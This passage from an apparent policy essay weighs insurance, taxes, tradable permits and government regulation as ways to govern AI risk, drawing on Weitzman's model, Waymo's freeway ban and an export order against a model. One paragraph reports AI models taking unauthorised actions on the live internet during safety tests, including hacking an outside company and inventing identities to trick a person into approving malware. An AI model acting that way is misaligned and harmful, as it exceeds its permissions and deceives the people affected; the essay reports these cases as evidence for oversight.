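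| Cost is 8, so developers run one block more | Costs 9 and prevents 9.5 of harm, a gain of 0.5 | Costs 9 and prevents 7.5 of harm, a loss of 1.5 |

Weitzman's formula gives the same answers:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Δ is the advantage of the price over the limit. σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about the cost (here 2² = 4). C″ is how fast the cost of each further block rises (2), and B″ is how fast the benefit of each further block changes (−1 or −5, negative because each block prevents less harm than the last). The price is better when B″ is −1 (Δ = 0.5), and the limit is better when B″ is −5 (Δ = −1.5).

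A price works well for routine AI errors, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong information about refunds, because a company that tests somewhat less in a year when testing is expensive does little damage. The thousandth mistake does about as much harm as the first.

If safeguards have to reach a certain strength to stop a terrorist from building a biological weapon with a model's help, falling slightly short could lose most of the protection. In such cases a fixed minimum is safer, provided the regulator knows roughly how strong the safeguards must be.

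The formula also assumes that cost and danger vary independently. A more capable model may be both more dangerous and more expensive to test, so a fixed price could lead to less testing when society needs more. This is another reason to prefer limits for the most advanced models.

Weitzman compared instruments that a government sets, so his result applies to insurance only by analogy. A discount for testing resembles a price, and a refusal to insure untested models resembles a limit. But an insurer chooses both to reduce its own claims. If a block of tests prevents 10 units of harm and the insurer expects to pay for only 3 of them, it has no reason to offer a discount of more than 3, and the developer will test too little.

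### Taxes and permits for AI

A government that wants to tax or cap a danger has to measure it. US sulphur dioxide permits worked partly because instruments in power plant chimneys could record emissions, but the risk from an AI model is not a physical quantity that an instrument can record.

Most proposals for AI therefore target something easier to count. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose giving companies tradable allowances for the computing they use to run their models. They also review taxes on computing, data centres' electricity and tokens, the fragments of text a model produces. Bornstein and Bedi aim to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete, rather than prevent accidents.

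One of the taxes they discuss would charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. They estimate that OpenAI uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer queries. The tax on that would be about $16 million a year, or 0.03 per cent of OpenAI's current annualised revenue. Even if its electricity use were ten times as high, the tax would be only about 0.3 per cent of revenue.

A much higher tax on computing power might slow the largest developers down, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. The tax would make safety tests more expensive, since they use computing power too, and the developer of a small model that was good at hacking would pay very little.

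Tradable permits for risk itself would also let developers exchange one kind of danger for another. If one developer sold its unused allowance for hacking risk to another whose model might help people make biological weapons, the total number of permits would stay the same, but the public would face a very different danger. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed limits can be better than tradable ones when the things being traded aren't good substitutes for each other.

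Bornstein and Bedi mention one idea better suited to safety, in which a developer would pay a deposit before releasing a model and get it back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set period. A start-up that could never pay for a disaster would at least have its deposit at stake, partly solving the problem of judgment-proof firms. But the start-up would also have a strong reason to hide problems until the period ended.

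### Waymo on California's freeways

The robotaxi company Waymo is a test case for how companies respond to public and private pressure. It stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction, and the cars were returning by late July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). The company also filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such cases.

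The repair did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another closed section, on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to the company's permit on 11 November.

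California's DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

The Route 101 incident involved no collision or injuries. An insurer that judged Waymo by its insurance claims would have had little reason to act, but the DMV could act on a near miss. In the summer, Waymo could largely decide for itself when its cars would return, but under the order it now has to convince the DMV that they can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

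The pause in other states is harder to interpret. Waymo said it wanted to "evaluate our performance". It may also have feared lawsuits, bad publicity or similar orders elsewhere, and the public record does not show which of these motives mattered. Private pressure probably contributed, but it had not kept the cars off the freeways before California intervened.

### What mistakes cost

California's ban could also make travel more dangerous. Waymo claims that its cars have 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. If that were true on freeways, and everybody affected by the ban switched to a car with a human driver, the ban would cause between five and six such crashes for each one it prevented. But Waymo's figure covers all its driverless miles, not just those on freeways, and an average is weak evidence of how its cars would behave around a road repair crew.

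When a government wrongly stops a product, nobody can buy it. The export order took Fable 5 away from everyone, and Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to its competitors would halt nearly all new releases. If one insurer wrongly refuses to cover an AI agent, its owner can try another. But insurers can make the same mistake together. According to CSIS, most of the 60 or more insurers that filed for AI exclusions used the same three standard clauses.

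A government can accept many false alarms if the danger is great enough. Suppose that withdrawing a model for three weeks costs society $1 billion. If leaving a dangerous model in use would cost $100 billion, withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 per cent. If the harm would be only $2 billion, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent.

Insurers and officials may both be too cautious about an unfamiliar risk. An insurer that refuses cover loses only a premium, however much its customer loses. An official is more likely to be blamed for a disaster than for useful products that never reached people. But an insurer has too little reason to be cautious about losses above its policy limit, which it does not have to pay.

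### Who escapes market pressure

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that insurers can enforce safety where regulators lack the staff, because an uncertified system would be "uninsurable, and therefore commercially unusable". That could be true for a small supplier whose clients insist on insurance, but not for the largest developers, which can pay for most accidents themselves. A developer can also sell to consumers, who rarely ask for a certificate.

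A law can bind all of these companies. Hadfield and Freedman argue that only government can set a minimum standard for everyone, and that such a standard protects a responsible developer from losing business to a careless one. In the race between two developers described earlier, a penalty of more than $2 billion for cutting safety work would have the same effect as customers switching, and it wouldn't depend on what customers could see.

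Market pressure is weakest when a developer uses a model only inside its own laboratory, because no customer can object and the public may not know that the model exists. The Hugging Face intrusion was one of several accidents of this kind. CSIS reports that Meta disclosed in August 2026 that one of its models had hacked an outside company during a similar test. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests. In one of those 10, a model invented identities to trick a person into approving a software update that contained malware.

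Direct regulation often misses internal use too. The voluntary American scheme gives officials access to a model only shortly before its release, when the developer may already have used it for months. But a legislature can change that, as California did with SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Reach across borders

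A customer can set contract terms for a supplier in any country. A bank in London can require its software supplier to test an AI agent whether the supplier is in Leeds or Bangalore. A government has less power over foreign companies, but it can have great power over foreign users of its own companies' products. The American export order cut off Fable 5 worldwide. Some European politicians called this power a "kill switch", according to Sobhan, and took it as a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

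Export controls can do nothing about a foreign open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Insurers and large customers could still refuse to deal with companies that use it, so they may have more influence over such models than a government that can't reach the developer.

However, insurers' goals differ between countries. In March 2026 four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that make AI a priority for specialised insurance, supported by a national system of reserves, to help companies adopt AI faster. CSIS reports that premiums for technology insurance in China had already grown by about 44 per cent in 2025, six times as fast as premiums overall. A state-controlled insurer that follows this policy may have less reason to turn away a risky customer, so a developer that finds American insurers too strict might find it easier to get cover from a Chinese one.

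### Legitimacy and capture

CSIS worries about leaving public safety to insurers, who are not accountable to voters and don't have to consider any harm beyond their own losses. State insurance commissioners approve policy wording, but they mainly check that insurers can pay claims and treat consumers fairly. Hadfield and Freedman make a similar argument about values, and cite a Quinnipiac survey in which nearly 70 per cent of American adults said government was doing too little to regulate AI. The survey is good evidence that people want more regulation, but they may disagree about what it should require.

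Government action isn't automatically more legitimate than market governance. Anthropic complained that the letter ordering it to suspend Fable 5 didn't explain the government's specific concern, and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company accepts that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law setting out a fair and transparent process. The order ended with another letter, in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, set conditions for lifting it, including cooperation over future models, and reserved the right to restore the controls. Congress did not vote on the order or the conditions for lifting it.

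Regulators can also come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call *capture*. George Stigler's classic 1971 explanation is that a company may gain millions from a favourable rule while each member of the public loses too little to fight it, so the company lobbies harder. AI regulators may also need developers' technical help. Anthropic, for example, has promised to send engineers to work alongside government evaluators and to supply computing power for their research. This should improve the tests, but evaluators who rely on a developer's staff and equipment may hesitate to criticise it.

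An insurer has some protection against capture by the developers it covers because it has to pay claims if it is too lenient, while an official's salary stays the same. But the insurer doesn't pay for losses above the policy limit, and it also needs to keep customers who could switch to a more lenient insurer. An official faces that second pressure only if developers can move to another state or country.

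Governments can also use their powers over AI for political ends. A federal court found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in their dispute over military uses of Claude. That case did not concern the export order, but it gives developers a reason to want strict limits on emergency powers. An insurer has fewer ways to punish a company for its opinions, since the company can usually buy cover elsewhere.

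### Whether private rules displace public ones

Hadfield and Freedman warn that voluntary schemes can weaken support for binding law, because they make it look as if someone is already dealing with the problem. Cyber insurance may be an example, since American officials waited ten years for insurers' data before Congress required some companies to report attacks. But Congress had passed only narrow cybersecurity laws before then, so it might have been just as slow without the insurers.

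Private rules can also prepare the way for public ones. Hadfield and Freedman describe how American railways agreed among themselves on time zones and signals, and how a private body now regulates thousands of stockbrokers under government supervision. In AI, Illinois and California passed laws on auditors in 2026, when AIUC was already selling insurance tied to its own certificate. Insurers have asked for some public rules because they need incident data that no single company can collect. So far there is little sign that AI insurance has made legislators less willing to act.

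Voluntary standards for developers may be a greater concern. After the export order, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for *jailbreaks*, the techniques that get past a model's safeguards. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to find and use. Officials had no agreed scale in June, and one might have helped them decide whether a flaw in Fable 5 justified withdrawing the model.

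Anthropic wants government to turn such standards into law and apply them equally to all developers. Until that happens, the companies that build the models will also decide which failures count as serious. Legislators could set a date for replacing the voluntary scale with a binding one, and require developers to report jailbreaks in the meantime so that officials can check the scores.
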